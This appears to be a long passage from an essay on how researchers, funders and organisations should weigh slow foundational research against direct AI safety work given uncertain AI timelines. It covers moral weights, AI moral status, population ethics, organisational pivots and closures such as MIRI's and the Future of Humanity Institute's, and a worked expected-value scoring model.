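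That example also suggests how to narrow the project. A funder mainly needs to know what has to start this year, so rough estimates of when each danger will arrive and how long it takes to prepare may be enough. Researchers can stop ranking dangers that depend on superintelligence unless one of them needs an unusually early start. They should also stop if the order wouldn't change which grants funders make.

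Someone who expects misaligned AI to account for nearly all the risk will see little value in the study, while someone who takes coups or pandemics seriously will see a lot. People also disagree about whether AI risk should compete with other existential risks for money. One commenter on the July analysis argued that funding for nuclear and pandemic risks should hold steady because AI might make both worse. Clatterbuck observed that if a funder puts them in the same category as AI and fixes the category's budget, any increase for AI has to come from the others.

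### The moral weights of animals

A moral weight is how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a human's. If a chicken's weight is 0.1, relieving ten chickens of a given amount of suffering does as much good as relieving one person of the same amount. The main users are donors who decide every year how to divide money between people and animals, or between species.

A commenter on the 2025 study of prioritisation explained why moral weights matter so much when comparing different causes. If people are 90% sure that a chicken's moral weight is between 0.01 and 0.9, someone comparing two chicken campaigns can ignore this uncertainty because it affects both equally, but someone comparing a chicken campaign with a human health programme can't.

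A more precise estimate of a chicken's moral weight relative to a person's doesn't always help. Suppose the same money could help either one person or 20 chickens to the same degree. The chicken campaign is better if the weight is above 0.05, which is within the plausible range, so research could change the decision. If the money could help 200 chickens, the threshold drops to 0.005, which is below the whole range, so the campaign is better at any plausible weight. A researcher can therefore limit the project to the comparisons that donors face and ask only whether the weight is above or below the threshold. The work should stop when every plausible weight gives the same answer.

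A bigger disagreement is whether moral weights will matter after transformative AI. One forum user expected advanced AI to end farming as an industry, because cultured meat would be cheaper and much better, and thought people would gladly pay the trivial cost of treating any remaining animals well. Moral weights would then matter mainly for donations over the next few years. Someone who works on animal welfare replied that most people are almost entirely indifferent to animal suffering, so AI built to reflect their values might permanently establish only a mild concern for animals, perhaps one that covers pets but not chickens.

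If the second view is right, AI companies also need to know soon what is at stake for animals. But they may learn more from a clear account of what animals can feel than from a precise number. Rethink Priorities' analysis suggests ensuring that AI training data includes information about animals' morally relevant capacities. A short project could help with this.

### The moral status of AI

AI companies will make some decisions about how to treat their systems before AI can give good advice on the subject, and lawmakers may later decide what protections those systems get. AI's advice would also be hard to trust, because it would come from systems trained by companies with a stake in the answer. Both are reasons for people to do some research now.

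Rethink Priorities has built a model that uses many theories of consciousness to assess AI systems. According to Davis, experts from major AI companies and universities discussed it at a workshop, which gave the researchers direct contact with possible users. The organisation also estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050. That estimate may help a funder judge the size of the field, but it would be little help to a company deciding what to do with an old model next month.

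Researchers could help companies by narrowing the question from whether an AI system is conscious to which protections are worth their cost. If a protection costs 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm to a system that matters morally, it is worth adopting when the chance that the system matters is above 2%. If it costs 25 units and would prevent the same harm, the chance must be above 50%. If credible estimates range from 5% to 30%, the company should adopt the first protection and reject the second, and a more precise estimate within that range would change neither decision. It could change the decision about a protection that costs 10 units, because the threshold for that one is 20%.

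A researcher with no interest in company policy could reasonably leave the full theory of consciousness for later. Others would object that today's protections may rest on the wrong idea of what could have welfare, so they would continue the basic work on that question, as Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues recommend. The case for continuing is strongest for people who fear that bad customs will become permanent and weakest for those who expect companies to ignore the findings.

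### Population ethics

Many funders can make decisions about existential risk without relying on population ethics, the comparison of futures with different populations, even though most of the people whom extinction would affect haven't been born.

The London organiser estimated that about £3,000 could save a life, so £60 million could save 20,000. Suppose the same money could instead lower the chance of human extinction in the next decade by one in 100,000. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives in expectation, so this would be the better use of the money even for a funder who gives future people no weight. If it lowered the chance by only one in ten million, it would save about 800 present lives in expectation, and the choice would depend on how much future people count. Population ethics is therefore most relevant to a funder considering small reductions in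 risk, or choosing between making the future longer and making it better.

A short guide to where the main theories agree and which grants they rank differently could help that funder this year. The case for a new theorem about which principles are incompatible is much weaker under this test, because it is hard to name anyone whose decisions it would change within five years, and AI may soon be good at finding such proofs. A philosopher with strong alternatives should usually stop or postpone a project that no one will use within five years.

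The argument for continuing this research is about later decisions. If humanity avoids a takeover, people may have to choose, perhaps quickly, how many beings to create and what lives to give them. A philosopher can defend a longer project if they think those choices will come soon, be hard to reverse and rely on existing human ideas, but has little reason to hurry if they expect a long period of reflection with good AI advice. The London organiser would not fully agree with either view. The organiser valued the Global Priorities Institute's philosophy for making the subject credible in universities, but was sceptical that people would solve philosophy soon and wanted some answers within a few decades.

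## What researchers, funders and organisations have chosen

Several organisations have closed, narrowed or given up slow research since 2020. Some said AI might arrive too soon for the research to be useful. Others gave reasons unrelated to timelines, and at least one gave no reason.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours made the clearest public choice based on timelines. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still researched careers in many other causes. On 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman announced a narrower focus in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The organisation thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.

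In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours explained that it was changing focus partly because of the likelihood that AGI would arrive soon. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms are in place, and thought it could help more people use that chance. It said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less to build the effective altruism community. It kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, but with a higher bar. It acknowledged that other problems would become more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

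80,000 Hours kept doing priorities research, and planned to spend more time working out which risks from advanced AI are biggest and how to reduce them. It also went ahead with publishing its career guide as a book. It already had a book deal and the text was nearly ready, so the objection that books take too long was much weaker.

One critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the analysis finished, although comparing causes had always been its core purpose. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good. That is true, but the best intermediate outcome to aim at can change. 80,000 Hours called its choice a bet, set a fairly high threshold for reversing it, and planned to identify signs that it was going wrong. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should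 work on AI.

### MIRI gives up on its own research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on the technical problem of building AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It now mainly tries to persuade governments and the public to halt frontier AI development. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

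The change took several years. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a research programme that began in 2017 and relied heavily on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the programme had largely failed, because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

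MIRI chose policy and communication in 2023. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, says GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

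In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within nine years, a five-year project is still more likely than not to finish first, so timelines alone would not have ruled out five more years of research. MIRI's low expectations for the research mattered at least as much, and MIRI had begun cutting back two years before ChatGPT came out.

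At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the choice, according to Bourgon's update. The dissenter accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term but thought MIRI was best at research. They wanted it to do technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards, and expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies than from new regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter on the update feared that MIRI would discourage people from technical research without gaining political influence.

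### People who stayed in slow research and people who left

MIRI's pivot also ended its Agent Foundations team, which worked on some of the most abstract questions in alignment. MIRI announced in *MIRI updates* that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would part ways with it at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team.

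Demski had been out of work for just over a month and hadn't found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on discussions of the decision, and later on grant applications and job hunting. For the sake of his sanity and happiness, he decided to mostly stop worrying about money for a while and return to research. His explanation doesn't depend on any forecast, and he may have expected transformative AI as soon as his former employer did.

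Others have weighed timelines explicitly and reached different conclusions. Ord now thinks he was wrong to let timelines put him off writing another book, while Levin probably won't finish his master's degree, because he expects work in the next few years to matter more. Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, where he helps shape how its models should behave. Their reasons may not be typical, because they all write publicly about AI strategy, and someone who leaves a philosophy department when a contract ends is much less likely to publish an essay about it.

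### Two organisations that continued

Forethought's researchers still do priorities research, but much of it is about the arrival of advanced AI. Their 2026 papers give different advice for different kinds of work. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob want more attention to decisions that people must make within a few years, while MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that some people plan for dates as late as 2045. Forethought's newsletter also published Ord's essay on broad timelines. These are individual researchers' views, not official statements of why Forethought chose its programme.

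Rethink Priorities still compares projects across causes, and Davis expects new donors to need these comparisons soon. The organisation rejects the claim that AI makes other work pointless.

That may explain part of the contrast with 80,000 Hours. A donor can act on a comparison within months, but someone who takes careers advice may need years of study or training before it leads to useful work. An adviser who expects AGI by 2030 therefore has more reason to change the advice. But the two organisations also disagree about how much good people can still do outside AI, and the difference in clients doesn't explain that.

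### Two closures at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did much of the early research on existential risk. It closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed increasing "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, wrote in its final report that bureaucracy had gradually suffocated it, according to the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

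Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* collects accounts from both sides of the institute's conflict with its university. The university stopped the institute from hiring in late 2020 and froze its fundraising. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed these measures were meant to stifle its work. Staff complained that receiving a small grant once took the equivalent of reading and writing 308 emails. A donor offered to pay for a larger COVID-19 forecasting project, but the project wasn't expanded because the university would have had too much trouble accepting the money.

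Some former staff partly blamed the institute itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. Cotton-Barratt thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bowerman, who had been the institute's assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world.

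The faculty has never made its reasons public, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. It may have objected to the research, the personnel or the administration, or had other funding priorities. None of the people quoted here blamed AI timelines. The closure is better evidence that slow research runs the ordinary risk of losing its host's support before the work is done. For a ten-year programme at a university, an estimate of V, the project's value before any discount for AI, should include that risk.

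The Global Priorities Institute began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute*. It closed in July 2025 and gave no reason in its farewell notice. The notice therefore gives no evidence that AI timelines led to the closure, or that it had the same cause as the closure of the other Oxford institute, which happened within 16 months of it. The Global Priorities Institute did say that researchers elsewhere would continue many lines of its work, and that its research agendas still contained many areas with substantial room for progress.

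### What funders have closed, and what they have refused

Coefficient Giving used to have a team that compared priorities within its work on global catastrophic risks. When Ozzie, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked publicly what had happened to it, the team's last leader replied that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". The grantmakers in each area knew more about their subjects and had better contacts than the team did, so it ended up supporting their projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants. Senior managers didn't think the team was on course to answer their most important strategic questions.

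Coefficient Giving's Worldview Investigations team also wound down in the second half of 2025, because its members, including Carlsmith, left for other jobs. The former leader said this left little capacity for pure research on catastrophic risks, though grantmakers there do a lot of research. Another user doubted that Ozzie's post was much evidence that the funder's staff now spend less time setting priorities. Ozzie replied that the first closure was some evidence that ambitious work on priorities had become more limited. The former leader's explanation shows that priorities researchers can struggle to find a use for their findings even inside a large funder.

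The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, has also closed. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers explains that they and their colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable. Many of the grants the manager found most exciting were also legally complex or risked harming the reputation of the fund's parent organisation. The manager mentions fast AI progress only as background, along with the arrival of many new funders and the prospect of billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The manager thinks spending that money well depends less on hours of grant evaluation than on noticing important considerations that others have underrated, which is also the aim of much priorities research.

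A new Transformative AI Fund has taken over part of the old fund's role. It focuses on early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI or deal with its other effects, whereas the old fund could support any work meant to improve the long-term future. Most of the old fund's recent grants were already about AI risk, so the change in practice is smaller than the difference in scope suggests. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

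Some applicants say funders' priorities have left their work without support. QURI, a small organisation that works on forecasting and estimation, has stopped most new work. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a member says that most effective altruist funders now focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. Two earlier sources of money for QURI's kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving, closed fairly quickly. This is one applicant's view. The member attributes the shortage to funders' choice of subject and does not say that funders feared the work would come too late.

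An advocate of reprogenetics says several funders have refused support because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for the work to matter. Reprogenetics is the use of reproductive and genetic technology to influence the genes of future children, in this case so that more people are intelligent enough to solve alignment. We have only the advocate's paraphrase of what the funders said. The advocate doesn't name them, and they may also have had ethical or scientific objections.

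The advocate guessed that the funders were either incoherent or meant something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years. If the children need about that long to grow up and start research, the project keeps 10% of its value on that forecast. A 40% chance would leave it with 60%, six times as much. A funder who refuses such a project because of timelines therefore needs a fairly definite forecast, not just an impression that AI is close.

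Some people who are very worried about AI favour the same kind of slow project. Bourgon says that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability and should first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers. Their plan depends on a long halt to AI development. One reader of the update argued that if a halt is likely to be short or fragile, people should start building the research field now so that researchers are ready to use the time. Another replied that uploading is many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI is probably only a few years away. The case for this kind of research may depend more on the chance of a halt than on forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive without one.

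### How the field divides its effort

Ord suspects that people working on transformative AI underrate projects that need five or more years to pay off. He sees far more calls for work aimed at very early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival. But such calls aren't a good measure of what people do, and he says it is hard to know how the field as a whole divides its effort across kinds of work. He thinks governments and most of the world, by contrast, prepare too little for early arrival.

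Levin is less worried. The calculation in *Timelines to what?* puts 44% of the weight on the years before 2029, and he isn't sure the AI safety field's allocation differs much from what that weighting implies. He doesn't give a count either.

Ord and Levin could both be right, because Ord is talking about how long projects take and Levin about which years they are meant to help. A five-year project started at the beginning of 2027 would be ready in 2032. About 38% of Levin's weight falls in 2032 or later, if it is spread evenly within each period. The field could prepare for those years with slow projects begun now or quick ones begun nearer the time. If it did only quick projects, its effort might match Levin's percentages, but Ord's complaint would still be justified.

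Rethink Priorities' staff count sorts research by what it compares, not by when it is expected to have an effect, so it can't show how much effort goes into slow research. A more useful survey would ask funders and research groups when they expect each project to have an effect, and how useful the project would be if transformative AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045. It would also have to weight the answers by money or staff, since a hundred short blog posts may take less effort than one research programme.

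### Why nobody can score these choices yet

A bet on AGI arriving soon can be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose one adviser gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 20%. The first therefore gives a 40% chance to AGI not arriving by then, and the second gives 80%. If it doesn't arrive, that favours the second forecast by two to one, which is only modest evidence. It is even weaker evidence about whether 80,000 Hours was right to change course, because that also depends on what its new work achieved and what its research into other careers would have achieved instead.

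Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. If governments agree to halt AI development, MIRI's campaign may have helped, or they may have acted for other reasons. A failure to agree wouldn't show that the abandoned research would have succeeded.

The number of organisations that moved in one direction isn't strong evidence either, because their decisions weren't independent. People who have the same colleagues and funders and read the same work can easily make the same mistake. Bowerman, Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy was that institute's biggest donor and also helped to start the Global Priorities Institute.

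Past successes have a similar weakness as evidence. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published nine years later, brought the danger of advanced AI to a wide audience. Ough reports that it grew out of one chapter of a planned book about catastrophic risks in general, so its importance would have been hard to predict at the start. If a similar institute opened in March 2026 and needed the same nine years, it would keep about 63% of its value on Ord's forecast, by the earlier straight-line estimate, and about 30% on Kokotajlo's forecast from that month. To match an alternative with immediate results, it would therefore have to be about 1.6 or 3.3 times as good. Its founder would also have to allow for all the institutes that never produced such an influential book.

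## Putting the estimates together for a person, a team and a field

A researcher can combine the four tests into one score. She divides the future into a few arrival scenarios, such as early, middle and late. For each scenario she multiplies four numbers: its probability, its leverage, the share of the project's payoff that would arrive in time, and the chance that nobody supersedes the work. She then adds the results and multiplies the total by the project's value if it succeeds:

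V × Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ × fᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)

Here p is the probability of scenario i, L its leverage, f the payoff share and s the chance that AI or other people supersede the work. As before, V should allow for failures unrelated to AI. Adding up p × f alone over the scenarios would give the survival chance. The loss from waiting has no separate symbol because s already accounts for it. If people must decide something before good AI advice exists, AI can't supersede the research that informs their decision.

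### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a philosopher in January 2027 is choosing between a five-year foundational project worth 5 units and direct work on AI safety that she could start immediately, worth 1 unit. The leverage figures are Levin's rough multipliers.

If transformative AI arrives before 2029, the project comes too late to help anyone. If it arrives between 2029 and 2036, 80% of the payoff comes in time, but there is a 50% chance that AI answers her question first. If it arrives later, the whole payoff comes in time, but AI has had longer to answer her question first, so the chance of that rises to 70%. The direct work becomes less relevant the later transformative AI arrives.

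| | Early (before 2029) | Middle (2029–2036) | Late (after 2036) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | |
| Project: payoff share | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | |
| Project: chance that nobody supersedes it | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Project: score, at 5 units | 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Direct work: share of value kept | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Direct work: score, at 1 unit | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

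Direct work scores higher than the project, 1.13 to 0.98. Two thirds of its score comes from the early scenario, to which she gives only a one in four chance. If leverage were the same in every scenario, the project would score higher, 1.33 to 0.75. To match direct work, the project has to be worth about 5.8 units with Levin's multipliers, but only about 2.8 with equal leverage.

If she thinks the early premium applies to the direct work but not to her project, she would use equal leverage for the project, and the project's estimate would be higher, at 1.33 to 1.13 for the direct work.

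Even with Levin's multipliers throughout, small changes to the estimates would reverse the result. The project comes out ahead if early leverage is 2.3 instead of 3, if early arrival has a 20% chance instead of 25%, or if the chance of being superseded in the middle scenario is below about 40%. Nobody can estimate these things that precisely, so she should treat a gap this small as a tie and decide on other grounds.

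An older formula of the same kind, from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), has the same problem. The paper compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with safety work for AI arriving in the five decades after that. It multiplied the relative likelihood of the early case by the relative relevance of today's work to it, then divided by the relative amount of work it would receive in total, since an extra year of work adds less to a larger total. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that the early case was 0.22 times as likely, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that its total resources would be a tenth as large. On these estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 3.3).

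But when he assumed that work done now makes all later work grow in proportion, work on the late case came out about one and a half times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so much that taking the lowest answer to each of the three questions gives a ratio of about 0.12, while taking the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

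### What the score leaves out

The direct work is worth 1 unit only if the philosopher is good at it. If she were 15% less effective than she assumed, the project would be worth more. Personal fit can easily make a bigger difference than that, especially for someone who has spent ten years learning one kind of work.

She may also need to retrain. A year of retraining would use up half the time available for direct work if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, and a fifth of a five-year stint otherwise. The score for direct work would then fall from 1.13 to about 0.68, well below the project's. If she could make the move in three months, it would fall only to about 1.02, still slightly above the project's. On these estimates, direct work is the better choice for someone who has an offer from a safety team, but not for someone who would have to start with an introductory course.

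What she learns from either kind of work could help with the other. The project would close the gap if it taught her things worth an extra 0.3 units to later safety work in the middle and late scenarios. But two years of drafting policy might show her which philosophical questions officials face, and so make a later project more valuable.

80,000 Hours suggests that people consider shortening the time their work takes to have an effect, whatever cause they work on. Suppose the philosopher spends six months on a short version of her project before turning to direct work. This takes up a quarter of her time for direct work in the early scenario and a tenth in the others, which lowers her direct-work score by about 0.23. If half of the short version's benefits arrive in time in the early scenario and all of them in the others, it has to be worth about 0.37 units, or about 7% of the full project's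 value, to make up for the loss. A clear statement of the problem and a list of failed approaches could well be worth that much.

She could also do the direct work first and start the project in January 2029 if transformative AI hasn't arrived. The project would then finish in 2034, so its payoff share in the middle scenario might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Even so, this plan scores about 1.48, compared with about 1.28 for doing only direct work for the same seven years. The reverse order scores at most 1.13.

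This order works only for projects that can wait. Forethought's note warns that people can't postpone all work aimed at a late arrival of transformative AI without losing something. A philosopher who gives up a university post, for example, may not get another.

### How a team should divide the work

A team can do direct work and a slow project at the same time, so it has to decide who does which. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with two people. Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 in research and 4 in outreach. If the group needs one person in each job, Dave should do the research, even though Carlie is better at it and he would have more impact in outreach. Together they then produce 8 units (1 + 7), instead of the 6 (2 + 4) they would produce with the jobs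 swapped.

This depends on Carlie changing jobs too. If Dave moves into research and she stays there, they produce only 3 units between them. Before giving up direct work because an engineer would be better at it, a philosopher should find out whether the engineer is willing to do it.

### Why a field should spread out when one person may specialise

The scores describe what one more person would add, and that changes as people move between direct work and foundational research. If every philosopher in the same position acted on the original scores, all of them would choose direct work because it scored 16% higher, and the field would have no foundational research.

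Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and the scores of 1.13 for direct work and 0.98 for foundational research apply when they are split evenly between the two. With logarithmic returns, effort should be proportional to those scores, so about 54 people should do direct work and 46 should do foundational research. If 80 were already doing direct work, one more person would add about 0.7 units there or about 2.4 in foundational research. The next person should then choose foundational research, even though direct work scored higher under the even split.

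A field that wants to do as much good as possible on average should spread its people across several scenarios, because the first few people to prepare for each one can take the easiest useful work. This holds even if the field isn't cautious in the way an investor might be.

Different arrival dates also call for different work. According to Forethought's note, detailed plans for using today's safety techniques would be most valuable if AI comes early, while outreach to students, building a safety field in China and supporting politicians still in junior posts would be more valuable if it comes late. Cotton-Barratt recommended separate efforts for early and late arrival rather than looking for one strategy that handles both well. He argued for a portfolio again in a 2017 talk on AI strategy.

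One person usually loses a lot by dividing their time this way. Someone who spent 46% of their career on foundational research and the rest on security engineering would probably do both poorly. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* compares a community to a software company, which does better if its founders don't each try to learn design, engineering and marketing. The guide says that the organisation's own advice to build flexible skills had pushed people towards general careers such as consulting, when the community needed more experts.

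The guide tells people to list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out the ideal number of people for each, and then ask how they can move the community towards that allocation. This only works if others respond. If nobody else will change course whatever the philosopher does, she should take the best opportunity the others have left open.

A community also has more reason than an individual to fund research into priorities, because many people can act on one discovery. 80,000 Hours suggests putting roughly 12% of a community's people into global priorities research, but says the figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. For a community of 3,000, that range is about 60 to 660 people. Rethink Priorities counted only about 23 full-time staff whose comparisons went beyond a single cause. The categories don't match exactly, and a short deadline would lower the ideal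 share, but the gap is large enough that priorities research could be worth expanding even if many of its slowest projects are not.

### Mistakes in combining the estimates

People can estimate each number sensibly and still combine them badly, for example by counting urgency twice. Suppose the philosopher believes early arrival has a 25% chance, but raises this to 50% because she would be least prepared for it, and then also applies the leverage of 3. Direct work then looks 2.7 times as good as the project, when her real beliefs make it less than 1.2 times as good. One sign of this mistake is that someone's probability of early arrival rose after they read about neglected problems, though they learned nothing new about AI progress.

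It is also easy to misapply neglect by treating it as a bonus for starting early, regardless of when AI arrives. In the comments on Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour, one reader argued that people who start sooner will do a larger share of the total work. Another replied that if they take the easy problems first, they leave harder ones for everybody else, so the gain cancels out. The extra weight therefore belongs to scenarios in which few other people will have time to contribute.

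Using separate averages for lateness and for being superseded also counts the early cases twice. The philosopher expects 67% of her payoff to arrive in time. If she assumes that AI would certainly supersede the project in the early scenario, its overall chance of being superseded is about 70%. If she then multiplies 0.67 by the remaining 30%, her score with equal leverage comes out at about 1.02 instead of 1.33. Anyone who gives a single chance of being superseded without saying when AI arrives may have made this mistake.

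Others reject every project that AI will probably supersede, or that would do nothing if AI came early, instead of discounting its value. The philosopher's project fails both tests if we count the early cases as superseded, yet it is easily the better choice when leverage is equal. Ruling out a project before estimating how valuable it would be is a bad sign.

Comparing whole areas is also a mistake when the choice is between particular projects. The philosopher needs to know whether her next project is better than the safety job she could get, even if AI safety matters more than moral philosophy on average. Cotton-Barratt concluded from his model that an unusually good opportunity in one area often beats a typical one in another. In the example, a foundational project worth 7 units would beat the direct work even with Levin's multipliers, though the typical one, worth 5, would lose.

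Finally, people often conclude that the work they already do happens to be best. Gregory Lewis illustrates this in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* with a character called Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is more interested in human welfare, he decides that the opera is best for that too. Lewis points out that even when two aims tend to go together, the best option for one is seldom the best for the other, much as the fastest servers in tennis aren't the best players. Oliver's reasoning is suspect because he keeps the same recommendation when the goal changes and finds new reasons to support it.

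A philosopher should be suspicious of her own reasoning if she once defended a ten-year programme because the long-term future is vast, and now defends the same programme because AI could finish it. If she means to hand the work to AI, her plan should have changed to suit that. Someone who always wanted to work at an AI company should also be suspicious if they conclude that doing so is best on any forecast.

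Lewis notes that someone can be biased and still right, and that convergence is less surprising when there are few options. Existing skills are also a legitimate reason to stay. Lewis admits that he made similar arguments for global poverty charities, and doubts that he stayed in medicine because of its merits.

### When to review the decision

The philosopher should write down her estimates when she makes her choice, so that if she later has doubts, she can tell whether the evidence has changed or only her mood. A short review every six months would be reasonable, with a fuller one in January 2029, when the early scenario ends. She should also review the choice whenever she finishes a stage of the work, since switching is easiest then.

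It helps to decide in advance what evidence would matter. In the example, her initial estimates narrowly favor direct work, and each row below changes only one of them.

| Evidence | Estimate it changes | The project moves ahead if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree on a slowdown, or independent measurements show less acceleration than companies report | Probability of early arrival | Below about 21% |
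| Many more people start preparing for early arrival | Early leverage | Below about 2.4 |
| AI agents keep failing blind tests in her field | Chance of being superseded in the middle scenario | Below about 40% |
| She finds a way to publish useful parts sooner | Payoff share in the middle scenario | Above about 95% |
| A funder or official promises to use the result | Value of the project | Above about 5.8 units |

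She shouldn't switch as soon as an estimate crosses one of these lines, because she could lose more by moving back and forth than she would gain from either choice. It might be sensible to switch only when the other option scores at least 1.5 times as much after allowing for the losses from moving. One critic of the constant discussion of timelines argues that a project whose value depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth doing. The critic has also seen people abandon projects that could have worked.

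Suppose instead that she had chosen the project, and that at the 2029 review AI hasn't arrived, the work is on schedule and her other estimates are the same. Finishing it would now score about 1.30, because the early scenario is no longer possible, while three years of direct work would score about 0.30. A forecast that moved AI's arrival a few months earlier would be no reason to stop. She should stop if AI agents could already do the remaining work well, or if the people she was writing for had made their decision without her.
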